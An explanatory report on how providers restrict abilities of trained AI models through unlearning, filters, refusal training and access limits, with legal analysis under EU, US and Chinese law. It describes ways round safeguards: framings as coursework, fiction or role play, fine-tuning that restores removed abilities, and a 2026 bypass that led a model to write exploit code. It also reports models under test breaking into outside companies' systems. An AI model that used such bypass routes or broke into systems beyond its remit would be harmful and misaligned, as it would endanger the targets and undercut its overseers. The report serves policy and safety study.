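# Restricting an AI model's capabilities after training: methods, reliability and use for legal compliance

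## What it means to restrict a trained model

Restricting a trained model means changing the model, or the service around it, so that the system stops doing a particular thing, such as helping with cyberattacks or making intimate images of real people. The model is usually a large language model that people already use. Methods range from training a new model to checking a customer's identity, and they differ greatly in how much of the ability they leave in place and how easily someone can restore it.

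Suppose a regulator tells a provider that its model must no longer help anyone write exploit code (programs that take advantage of software flaws). The provider could act in four places.

The provider could use data filtering, which removes text that teaches exploit writing from the training data before training. The model on the market has already learned from that text, so the provider would have to train a replacement.

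The provider could change the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes. Further training might teach the model to refuse such requests. More ambitiously, the provider could try unlearning, which covers any method meant to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge or abilities without retraining it from scratch.

A developer could leave the trained model unchanged and put filters around it. The usual filter is a safety classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as prohibited.

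The provider could instead change who has access. Exploit code, for example, is dual-use knowledge, meaning that it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Security testers write exploits to find holes before criminals do. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worry that unlearning such knowledge may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They suggest giving ordinary users the restricted model and approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers, the full one. The provider then has to verify who its customers are and what they intend, which is hard.

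In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) sort the technical options into controlling the data, the learning and the surrounding system, and argue that none is enough alone. Developers seem to agree in practice, since the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes them layering safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. However, the report also describes tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, still got past safeguards about half the time.

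### Why nobody can simply delete a skill

A language model is a very long list of weights and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text to predict the next word fragment. The weights start out random, and pretraining largely determines their final values. The model processes an enormous quantity of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct next fragment slightly more probable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained small research models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion fragments.

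Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. It adjusts the model's parameters in the same way as the original training. Providers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and to teach it to refuse certain requests.

Training does not assign each skill to its own location in the weights. A batch containing a tutorial on memory flaws shifts many of the same weights as a batch of ordinary C programs, and later batches shift them again. Writing an exploit also draws on abilities worth keeping, such as reading code, understanding how a computer lays out memory, and debugging. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that no one can cleanly identify, target and delete a particular piece of information in a model's weights, the way an administrator can delete one database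 row without affecting the others. A provider can instead delete material from the training dataset and train again from scratch. For today's largest models this is often prohibitively expensive, which is why cheaper unlearning methods exist.

### Capability and behaviour, removal and suppression

A model's behaviour is what it does in ordinary use. Its capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to get it to. For example, a model might decline a plain request for an exploit but write a working one when the user presents the request as coursework. Refusal training has changed that model's behaviour but not its capability. Siddiqui and colleagues note that attackers have widely used educational framings to get around such training.

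A similar distinction applies to methods. Removal changes the weights so that they no longer contain the knowledge or skill, while suppression leaves it in the weights but keeps it from showing in outputs. An output filter that catches exploit code is an example of suppression, since the code returns as soon as someone switches the filter off. The clearest case of removal is a replacement model trained without any exploit material, although a model with strong general programming ability might still work out some of the missing material.

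Most methods that adjust an existing model's weights fall somewhere between removing a capability and suppressing it, and their names don't reliably show where. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, training on examples of good behaviour, or on human preferences between answers, mainly suppresses capabilities. Certain unlearning methods are meant to remove them, but Siddiqui and colleagues also cite newer evidence that traces of the lost knowledge can survive and re-emerge. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted at the start of O'Brien and colleagues' paper, found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. Nobody can confirm that a skill is missing by inspecting the weights. To tell whether an unlearning method removed a capability or only suppressed it, researchers have to attack each restricted model and measure how much of the capability returns.

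If the regulator says the model "must no longer help", the demand is on its face about behaviour, and a good filter might satisfy it. A demand that the model "must no longer be able to" help is about capability and is much harder to meet. Bogen and colleagues make the related point that the right technique depends on the exact legal provision, and perhaps on whether the unwanted material appears only under unusual, adversarial use.

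### Records, facts and fields of ability

"Unlearning" can mean trying to make a model lose particular training records, particular facts, or whole areas of ability. Much confusion comes from assuming that what is true of one of these targets is true of the others.

The research began with training records. Under European data protection law, a person can ask a company to erase their personal data, and researchers asked whether the data's influence should also be removed from a model trained on it. Whether the law requires this is still disputed, but the target is well defined. The provider can identify the records, and the obvious standard of comparison is a model trained without them.

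Facts are harder to remove, because a model can produce a fact even if no record of it was in the training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A provider could retrain without any document containing the number, and the new model might still produce it because it learned from other documents what phone numbers look like. They also describe a model that was not trained on a person's data but still reveals her health status, by combining details that a user typed in with patterns learned from data about similar people.

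There is no definite list of things to delete for a field of ability, such as exploit writing or virology, because a skill can come from thousands of individually harmless documents. The developer has to work from samples of what the model should lose (the forget set) and what it should keep (the retain set). Li and colleagues built their biology forget set from research papers and their cybersecurity one from documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. They kept their test questions out of the process because they wanted methods that could unlearn a whole area from limited examples. The loss has to extend beyond the forget set without reaching useful neighbouring knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues think this makes success in this kind of unlearning hard to define, let alone evaluate.

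An order about exploit code targets an area of ability. Researchers also disagree about what "removal" means here. Bogen and colleagues use the word only for taking data out of the training set and for some methods that approximate the same result. They class most techniques that modify a trained generative model as suppression of outputs. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that unlearning a behaviour can at least aim at removal. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but a provider that told a regulator it had "removed" something could be using the word in either sense.

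### Hosted and open-weight models

The way a provider releases a model determines which of the four places it can still reach afterwards. Users access a hosted model only through the provider's service, and the weights stay on machines the provider controls. The provider can therefore swap in altered weights, tighten a filter or close an account, and the change applies to everyone who uses the service. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but Li and colleagues argue that the provider can still apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before putting the model into service.

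Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The developer may ship a safety classifier with the model, but whoever runs it can leave the classifier off. The developer also cannot revoke a user's access. Anyone with the skill and some computing power can fine-tune the model in any direction, including back towards an ability the developer tried to remove. O'Brien and colleagues call this freedom to modify the defining challenge for the safety of open models.

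*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy on open-weight models, states that developers cannot recall a model after release. They can stop distributing the old version and publish a restricted one, but users who want the old version will keep it. If the exploit-code order concerned an open-weight model, filters and access lists would not stop people running their own copies. Changes to the data or the weights would help only with versions not yet released, and only if they survived deliberate tampering. Li and colleagues concede that their unlearning work does not address relearning (recovering a lost ability by fine-tuning the model again) in open models.

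Open-weight releases can also limit how long a restriction on a hosted model is effective. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, restricting a hosted model keeps an ability out of general reach only for months, unless open-weight developers adopt a lasting restriction of their own.

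### WMDP, the usual measuring instrument

Anyone claiming that a model has lost hazardous knowledge needs a way to measure that knowledge. Research in this area often uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Li and colleagues published it together with their unlearning method, RMU. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. One mild cybersecurity question is about what a certain length setting does in LibFuzzer, a tool that looks for bugs by feeding a program random inputs.

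Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. The standard procedure counts whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Successful unlearning should lower the score to about 25% and no further. A score of 5% would be a bad sign, because a model must have some representation of which answer is right to avoid it that reliably.

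Researchers can also measure how well an attack works by its recovered share, which is the fraction of the lost above-chance accuracy that the attack restores. If a model scored 65% originally, 25% after unlearning and 55% after an attacker fine-tuned it, it lost 40 percentage points and regained 30, so the recovered share is 75%.

A low score should give a regulator some reassurance, but the evidence is indirect. A public test made of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, on the theory that a model without this knowledge probably lacks the dangerous material too. Their one check used 122 biology questions that they had set aside as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr, a 7-billion-weight model, scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and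 after unlearning. That is decent support for the proxy in biology, but it covers only one small model and one format, and it does not bear on cybersecurity.

The 25% floor is also unreliable, because models can answer some questions without seeing them. O'Brien and colleagues found 405 biology questions, 31.81% of that part of the test, that models could answer from the options alone. A model that got all of these right and guessed blindly at the rest would score about 49%. This is an upper limit on the score a model could get through shortcuts, because answering from the options can also take real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, illustrates the difference with a question whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the soda can because it is the only drink on the list, or it might infer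 that the question concerns recycling and answer from what it knows about that subject.

Guessing can also distort measurements of recovery. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 cybersecurity questions put to an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 questions where an attack raised accuracy, compared with 14% of the other seven. The sample is very small, but the difference raises the possibility that some apparent recovery of knowledge is recovery of test-taking skill.

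WMDP's cybersecurity questions cover the stages of an attack, from gathering information on a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in, but they are multiple choice, so they don't directly test whether a model can write the code covered by the exploit-code order. Li and colleagues caution that a high-scoring model may lack the reasoning to combine its knowledge into the steps that a weapon requires. Suppressing knowledge can produce a low score as easily as removing it, so a low score would not show what happens when a determined user asks the model to write the exploit.

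## What regulators can require of a model already on the market

Regulators in the European Union, the United States and China can all act against a model after its release, but none of their main powers expressly allows them to order a provider to remove a capability from the weights. They can require the provider to reduce risk, use lawfully obtained data or correct the model's output, and in some cases they can take the whole model off the market or order the provider to destroy it. A provider might still have to remove a capability if it finds no other way to comply.

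### Mitigation, withdrawal and recall under the AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which are trained on large amounts of data and can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission enforces that chapter through its AI Office. Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may make three kinds of request to a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It may request that the provider comply with general duties on matters such as documentation and copyright. It may request measures to mitigate a systemic risk, the Act's term for serious harm that could spread widely, for instance to public health or security. It may also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

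The EU's code of practice for these models treats cyber offence as a systemic risk, so an order about exploit code would most naturally be a mitigation request. The AI Office could first demand documents, a power set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, and then evaluate the model. According to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission may request mitigation only if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, although a provider would presumably challenge a recall in court if the evidence for it were weak.

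Although these measures are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for not carrying them out. According to the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025), the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and its enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act does not specify which "mitigation measures" a provider must use. They could include a safety classifier, more refusal training, unlearning or customer checks, and the article seems to let the provider choose any that reduces the risk. But a specific method can become compulsory through the structured dialogue that the AI Office may open before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments in that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.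 A provider that had committed to making its model unlearn how to exploit software vulnerabilities would then be legally required to do so, even though the Act does not mention unlearning.

Whether these measures require changes to a model's weights depends mostly on how the provider released it. For a hosted model, a good enough filter might satisfy a mitigation request, and the provider might restrict availability by serving only vetted security firms. A recall is also simple, because the provider can switch the model off. An open-weight provider has fewer options. The Commission's guidelines allow an open-source licence to forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, and they allow providers to verify users before a download as long as the checks do not discriminate unfairly. However, licence terms do little to stop someone who intends to commit a crime, and a recall cannot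 retrieve copies that people already have. To get effective mitigation from such a provider, the Commission would have to seek changes to the weights of the next version.

So far the Commission has confirmed taking only the mildest of these steps. On 29 August 2026 its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent formal information requests to model providers. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business news site, puts the number of providers at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The requests concerned systemic risk and followed a summer in which models being tested broke into outside companies' systems. An information request does not change a model, but the commentary mentions predictions that the first corrective measures would follow within months.

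The commentary also identifies a gap in the Act, whose definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The OpenAI model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face was an internal one that the company never planned to release, so lawyers can argue about whether the Act's duties cover such a model. The same argument could arise after a withdrawal if the provider stopped selling a model but its staff kept using it.

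### The exception for older models

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Under the guidelines, these providers "are not required to conduct retraining or unlearning of models" where this is impossible for actions performed in the past, where some information about the training data is unavailable, or where retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

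A provider that relies on this excuse must disclose and justify the fact in its copyright policy and in its public summary of training content. Both documents concern what the model was trained on, so the excuse seems narrow, meant for cases such as a developer that trained on books whose owners had refused permission and kept no full record of which books they were. The passage does not mention dangerous abilities, and Article 93 has no exception for older models. The European Commission says the guidelines are not legally binding, although they will guide its enforcement.

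A provider whose 2024 model helped with cyberattacks would therefore be unwise to rely on this sentence. It may even count against the provider, because if the Commission thought it necessary to excuse some providers from retraining or unlearning, it presumably thinks others might have to do it, at least to repair past problems with data. This is an inference from a non-binding text, but the AI Act's own articles offer even less guidance on the question.

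### The ban on intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material

From 2 December 2026, the AI Act will also include a ban aimed at particular outputs. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter II*. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million. Lawmakers had pressed for the ban since the controversy in late 2025 over undressed images of people made with the chatbot Grok, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*.

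A recital in the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), narrows that wording, which might otherwise seem to outlaw any image generator that someone could misuse. Recitals are explanatory passages that guide courts but are not themselves rules. According to the recital, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate or manipulate images in general. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended for the prohibited material, or one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A business that uses somebody else's system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the material, so prevention falls mostly to the provider.

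An ordinary image generator's compliance therefore depends on whether its safeguards are adequate. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, refusal training, output filters, limits on use and ways for people to report abuse. Unlearning is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or hears about, including new ways around the safeguards, so it would have to repair a filter that worked at launch but later failed.

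The ban therefore sets a requirement for the system's outputs and leaves the method open. This makes sense because an image model can produce banned images by combining two lawful abilities, drawing nude bodies and drawing a recognisable person. The combination is lawful if the person consented, and no setting of the model's weights can represent whether they did. A provider could try to remove nudity altogether, but that would also remove artistic and medical images that the ban does not cover. For systems intended to make intimate images of real people, the recital instead calls for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

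Child sexual abuse material raises no such question of consent, and the model's weights matter more in this case. Bogen and colleagues single out training data containing this material as a case where removal may be necessary, though still not enough to control what the model produces.

The requirements are least clear for open-weight image models. Providers must allow for foreseeable circumvention, but only circumvention "without significant technical modification". Full retraining is clearly a significant modification, and a cleverly worded prompt clearly is not. The case that matters most in practice is harder to classify, because it involves a cheap fine-tune packaged so that others can apply it in a few clicks. If that counts as significant, the provider of an open model could comply by using safeguards that hobbyists routinely remove. If it does not, the provider needs changes to the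 weights that survive fine-tuning. Under the recital, corrective measures should also be reasonable in light of how the provider released the system, "such as open-source releases", which suggests some leniency but does not settle whether such a fine-tune is significant.

### Personal data inside a model

Data protection law goes further in regulating what a model's weights contain, but only for information about people. The right to erasure, in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies on listed grounds, for example when a person has withdrawn consent or the company used the data unlawfully. Whether the right also covers trained models is still disputed. If it does, Bogen and colleagues point out that many thousands of people might make requests, and the provider might have to retrain the model repeatedly even if it handled them in batches. They consider it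 an extreme reading of the article to require deleting an entire model at one person's request.

What regulators can require of a trained model depends largely on whether it contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this question in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The Board said the answer depends on the model. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the data of people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or not. Authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

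That is close to a test of capability. A chatbot that refuses to give out a person's address would fail if a known attack could reliably extract it. A filter might help a hosted model pass, since outsiders can query the model only through the service. For an open-weight model, authorities would have to consider what someone could do with direct access to the weights.

Where a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, the Board says an authority can impose a fine, temporarily limit processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. Where that is not possible, the authority can order erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, if the step is proportionate. The Opinion also says that techniques applied after training that attempt to remove or suppress personal data can count in the developer's favour when an authority weighs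 the developer's interests against those of the people concerned.

Article 58 of the GDPR allows an authority to order a company to bring its processing into compliance "in a specified manner", which seems broad enough to include an order to use unlearning. Of the powers discussed here, this comes closest to a power to require a specific method that changes a model's weights. But the order would have to concern personal data. It could cover what a model has memorized about someone's medical history or perhaps their face. Knowledge of how to write an exploit is not personal data, so a regulator could not use the GDPR to have it removed.

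### American orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete trained models. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, misled users about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos or videos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case about Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children that had collected data without proper parental consent. It had to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million.

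Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, by analogy with making a wrongdoer hand over ill-gotten profits. The remedy deletes all of the model's weights, so the FTC does not need to know which weights store which skills, or decide where a skill begins and ends.

The remedy is nevertheless poorly suited to restricting capabilities, because it depends on how the company obtained the data and hardly at all on what the model can do. After complying, Everalbum could in principle have licensed a lawful set of photographs and trained a new system that recognised faces just as well. Conversely, the FTC would have no ground for this kind of order against a model that learned to write exploits from lawfully obtained public code, however dangerous the model was. Destroying a photo app's face recogniser sets back one product, whereas destroying a general-purpose model because of one improperly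 obtained dataset would deprive many users of abilities unrelated to the violation. The two settlements do not show how the FTC would handle such a case, and a company facing it would have strong reasons to litigate rather than settle.

### China's duty to correct output

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, come closer to naming a technical fix. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and remove it. It must then correct the problem through measures such as training the model further, and report to the authorities.

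Article 14 requires a provider to correct its model after a particular illegal output, not merely because the model could be pushed into producing one. The article gives further training, which alters the weights, only as an example of a corrective measure, and fine-tuning a model to refuse would qualify just as unlearning would. It also sets no test for whether the correction worked.

An earlier draft was stricter. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed that providers should filter content and also, within three months, use further training or similar means to prevent the model from generating it again. The final text dropped the deadline and the explicit aim of preventing a repeat. Under the draft, a provider could have used such means in good faith and still failed to prevent a repeat, since a model can produce the same kind of content in response to a differently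 worded request.

### Where unlearning could serve the AI Act

Even if regulators rarely name unlearning, providers might use it to meet a broader duty. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) identifies six possible uses of unlearning to meet such duties under the AI Act. The analysis covers only methods that change a model's parameters, so it excludes filters.

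They start from the standard mathematical definition, which compares unlearning with retraining. Training involves chance, so retraining without the forget set could yield many slightly different models, and so could running an unlearning method on the original. The method is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every property B that a resulting model might have,

P(unlearned model has B) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model has B) + δ,

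and the same holds with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no property can be more than about 10.5% likelier in one case than in the other. With both numbers at zero, the unlearned models are statistically indistinguishable from retrained ones, and researchers speak of exact unlearning.

Nobody can measure this directly on a large model, because that would require retraining it many times. Marino and colleagues suggest that the measurement would be irrelevant to much of the AI Act anyway. For each use, they propose checking the outcome that the legal duty concerns. If a provider unlearns mislabelled scans to make a medical system more accurate, for example, accuracy is the obvious thing to measure.

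| Possible use of unlearning | AI Act articles | Sign of success | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising accuracy | 9, 15 | Accuracy reaches an appropriate level | Finding the bad data; forgetting only part of it may backfire |
| Reducing bias | 9, 55 | Smaller gaps between groups, fewer biased outputs | Unlearning cannot supply data that was missing |
| Resisting attacks that extract confidential training data | 9, 15, 55 | The attacks fail | Forgetting some records can expose others; new attacks often succeed |
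| Undoing data poisoning (training examples planted by an attacker) | 15, 55 | The planted effect disappears | Poisoned examples look like clean ones; most current methods fail |
| Preventing other dangerous outputs | 9, 55 | Tests of the specific behaviour improve | No clear forget set; useful knowledge goes too |
| Avoiding copyright infringement in outputs | 53 | Fewer outputs close to protected works | Similar outputs can arise from other data |

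Articles 9 and 15 apply to high-risk systems, such as certain medical and hiring tools, but the 2026 amendments have postponed those duties. Article 53 applies to general-purpose models, and Article 55 applies only to those with systemic risk.

An order to restrict a model's ability to write exploit code belongs in the fifth row, where the obstacles are probably the hardest. With poisoned data, there is at least a definite set of examples to find, but no such set exists for a whole area of ability. Marino and colleagues conclude that formal guarantees are difficult or impossible in this case.

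Marino and colleagues also identify two questions that lawmakers have left open. The first concerns the Act's requirement that high-risk systems have properly governed training data. They think unlearning cannot cure a breach of this duty, because the duty applies to the dataset, but they are unsure whether a provider that repairs the dataset must also remove the bad data's influence from models already trained on it. The second concerns copyright owners who have opted out of having their works mined for training. If a developer used the works anyway, Marino and colleagues assume that the violation took place during training and that later unlearning cannot undo it. Unlearning might still prevent further violations when the model produces output. The Commission's exception for older models excuses providers from unlearning in some cases, but it does not establish which copyright violations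 unlearning would cure.

Marino and colleagues nonetheless see "great potential" in unlearning and want lawmakers to endorse it explicitly as a compliance tool. That looks premature given the problems they list. By their account, most current methods fail against poisoning, training with mathematical privacy guarantees is a safer defence against confidentiality attacks, and practitioners worried about copyright tend to prefer prompts and moderation. The paper surveys possibilities and reports no new experiments, so their optimism depends on future research. Their suggestion to measure the outcome a legal duty concerns is useful whether or not unlearning proves reliable.

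### Fixing the result or naming the method

Legislators who wanted to close these gaps could require a result, for instance that the model not give effective help with exploits, or a method, for instance that the provider make the model unlearn a given body of material.

A rule that requires a result, rather than a particular method, targets what the public cares about. It also lets providers, who know their own systems, choose the technique. The best technique for a hosted chatbot may be useless for a downloadable model, and a better one may appear next year. Under a rule that requires a method, a provider could apply the required method faithfully and comply fully even if the model still misbehaves, for example by producing a phone number that retraining was meant to remove.

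Compliance with rules about results is hard to measure. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that external model evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent. A provider will also tend to meet a rule about outputs with the cheapest layer that works, usually a filter, which leaves the capability in the weights. That may be acceptable while the weights stay on the provider's machines, but a thief who takes them gets the capability without the filter. The AI Office already counts the theft of model parameters, or a model copying itself outside the provider's systems, as a serious incident that providers of models with systemic risk must report.

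The best argument for naming a method is that an inspector can check whether a provider filtered its dataset or deleted a model far more easily than whether the model is now harmless. A small company can also follow an instruction without a research department. Naming a method also lets a regulator require a change to the weights that nobody would notice from the outputs. This approach works well where the method is settled and its effect is known, as with the FTC's deletion orders. Unlearning does not meet those conditions, since a provider could respond to an order to "unlearn" with a method that only suppresses the capability.

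EU law mixes the two approaches by naming methods that providers may follow but don't have to. A provider that follows an approved code of practice can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission will then concentrate on monitoring whether the provider keeps to the code. A provider that does not follow the code must explain how its measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the code's, and may face more requests for information and access. Formal technical standards, once they exist, will carry more weight than the code, because following them creates a legal presumption that the provider has complied.

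With a safe route, attackers may learn to defeat the method while the presumption of compliance still stands. The intimate-imagery ban partly addresses this problem by tying adequacy to the current state of the art and requiring providers to respond when people get around their safeguards. A regulator writing the exploit-code order could do the same and also specify the kinds of attack the restriction must withstand, which the ban leaves vague. These might be persistent and inventive prompting for a hosted model, but would have to include fine-tuning for an open-weight model.

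## Refusals, filters and access limits on hosted models

Providers restrict hosted models mainly with access limits, filters and trained refusals. Only refusal training changes the weights, so providers can alter most of these restrictions within days. However, anyone who finds an unguarded route to the model can still use the restricted ability.

### The layers a request passes through

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has published enough about its safeguards for readers to trace how they handle a request for Claude to write an exploit.

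The provider first checks a request against the user's access tier, which sets the models and permissions available to their account. This check relies on what the provider knows about the customer, such as their organisation, payment details or location, and ignores the content of the request. The provider can withdraw access at once, but granting it to the right people takes longer because someone has to check who they are.

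Anthropic's input classifier for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, screens traffic in two stages, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). A probe checks all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. Anything the probe flags goes to a separate language model, and the service combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. The classifiers cannot check whether a user who claims to be testing their own company's network really works there. A provider can change what the classifiers block by moving the threshold or training a new classifier. Training a new one took Anthropic less than three weeks in June 2026.

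If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. The refusal depends on the whole conversation, including any false context the user has supplied. Anthropic tested Opus 5 without its classifiers on harmful requests in seven languages, and the model responded harmlessly to 96.34% of them. In several subject areas, the failures clustered in requests framed as mock-ups, fiction or role play. Changing a trained refusal takes further training, which may also shift other behaviour. A provider can act more quickly through the system prompt, a set of instructions that it places ahead of every conversation. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the share of harmless responses rose to 98.54%. Businesses that build their own products on the model have to write their own system prompts.

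An output classifier screens what the model produces. It can catch harmful material that came from an innocent-looking request, and in an image service it can examine the picture itself. The provider can replace the classifier without changing the main model.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as its most capable public model. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's own apps make this switch automatically and notify the user. Developers who connect their own software don't get the automatic switch by default, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026). The switch limits the user to the older model's abilities, which still include a good deal of security work. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 with its safeguards on performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

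Staff can also look for misuse afterwards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced that it would store all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, which a check on one conversation could miss.

Providers can change these layers quickly. At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards made the model less effective at helping to build advanced language models, without the user being told. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and its later announcement that such requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The system card recorded the change on 11 June, two days after release. Such speed helps a provider comply with an order, but an inspector's test results can soon be out of date.

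### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted organisations that defend critical software. According to the system card, the two versions have the same underlying weights, so they differ in their safeguards.

In Anthropic's tests of those safeguards, outsiders competing for rewards spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting the model that unlocks a wide range of prohibited tasks. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic warned at launch that preventing every such jailbreak was probably impossible.

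Three days later, on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic employees. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they needed internal controls for checking users' nationality.

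The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a prompting method that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, described only the discovery of minor, already known flaws. The company's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, mentions the exploit code.

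Anthropic objected mainly that other models had the same ability. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked to reproduce the exploit demonstration did so. The company argued that such a narrow bypass should not force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

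If Anthropic's tests are right, the objection is convincing about this finding, since an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. It is less convincing about the safeguards, because officials may have worried that a bypass that worked on an easy task would also work on a hard one. Anthropic replies that most bypasses are narrow and that this one exposed none of the abilities that distinguish Mythos 5 from other models.

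The government's reasoning is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the letter cited national security without giving details, and officials provided only verbal evidence of a bypass. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company no longer needed an export licence. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, the technical case for the original order looks weak.

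On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

Anthropic probably did not change Fable 5's weights. Although it does not explicitly say that they stayed the same, it attributes the fix to the new classifier and mentions no retraining. The US government therefore seems to have accepted a restriction that left the ability in the model. It could not have accepted the same fix for an open-weight model, because users can run such a model without the classifier.

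The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. After the model returned, Anthropic published the categories its cybersecurity classifiers use and a draft severity scale.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, testing a network by breaking into it | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
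| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
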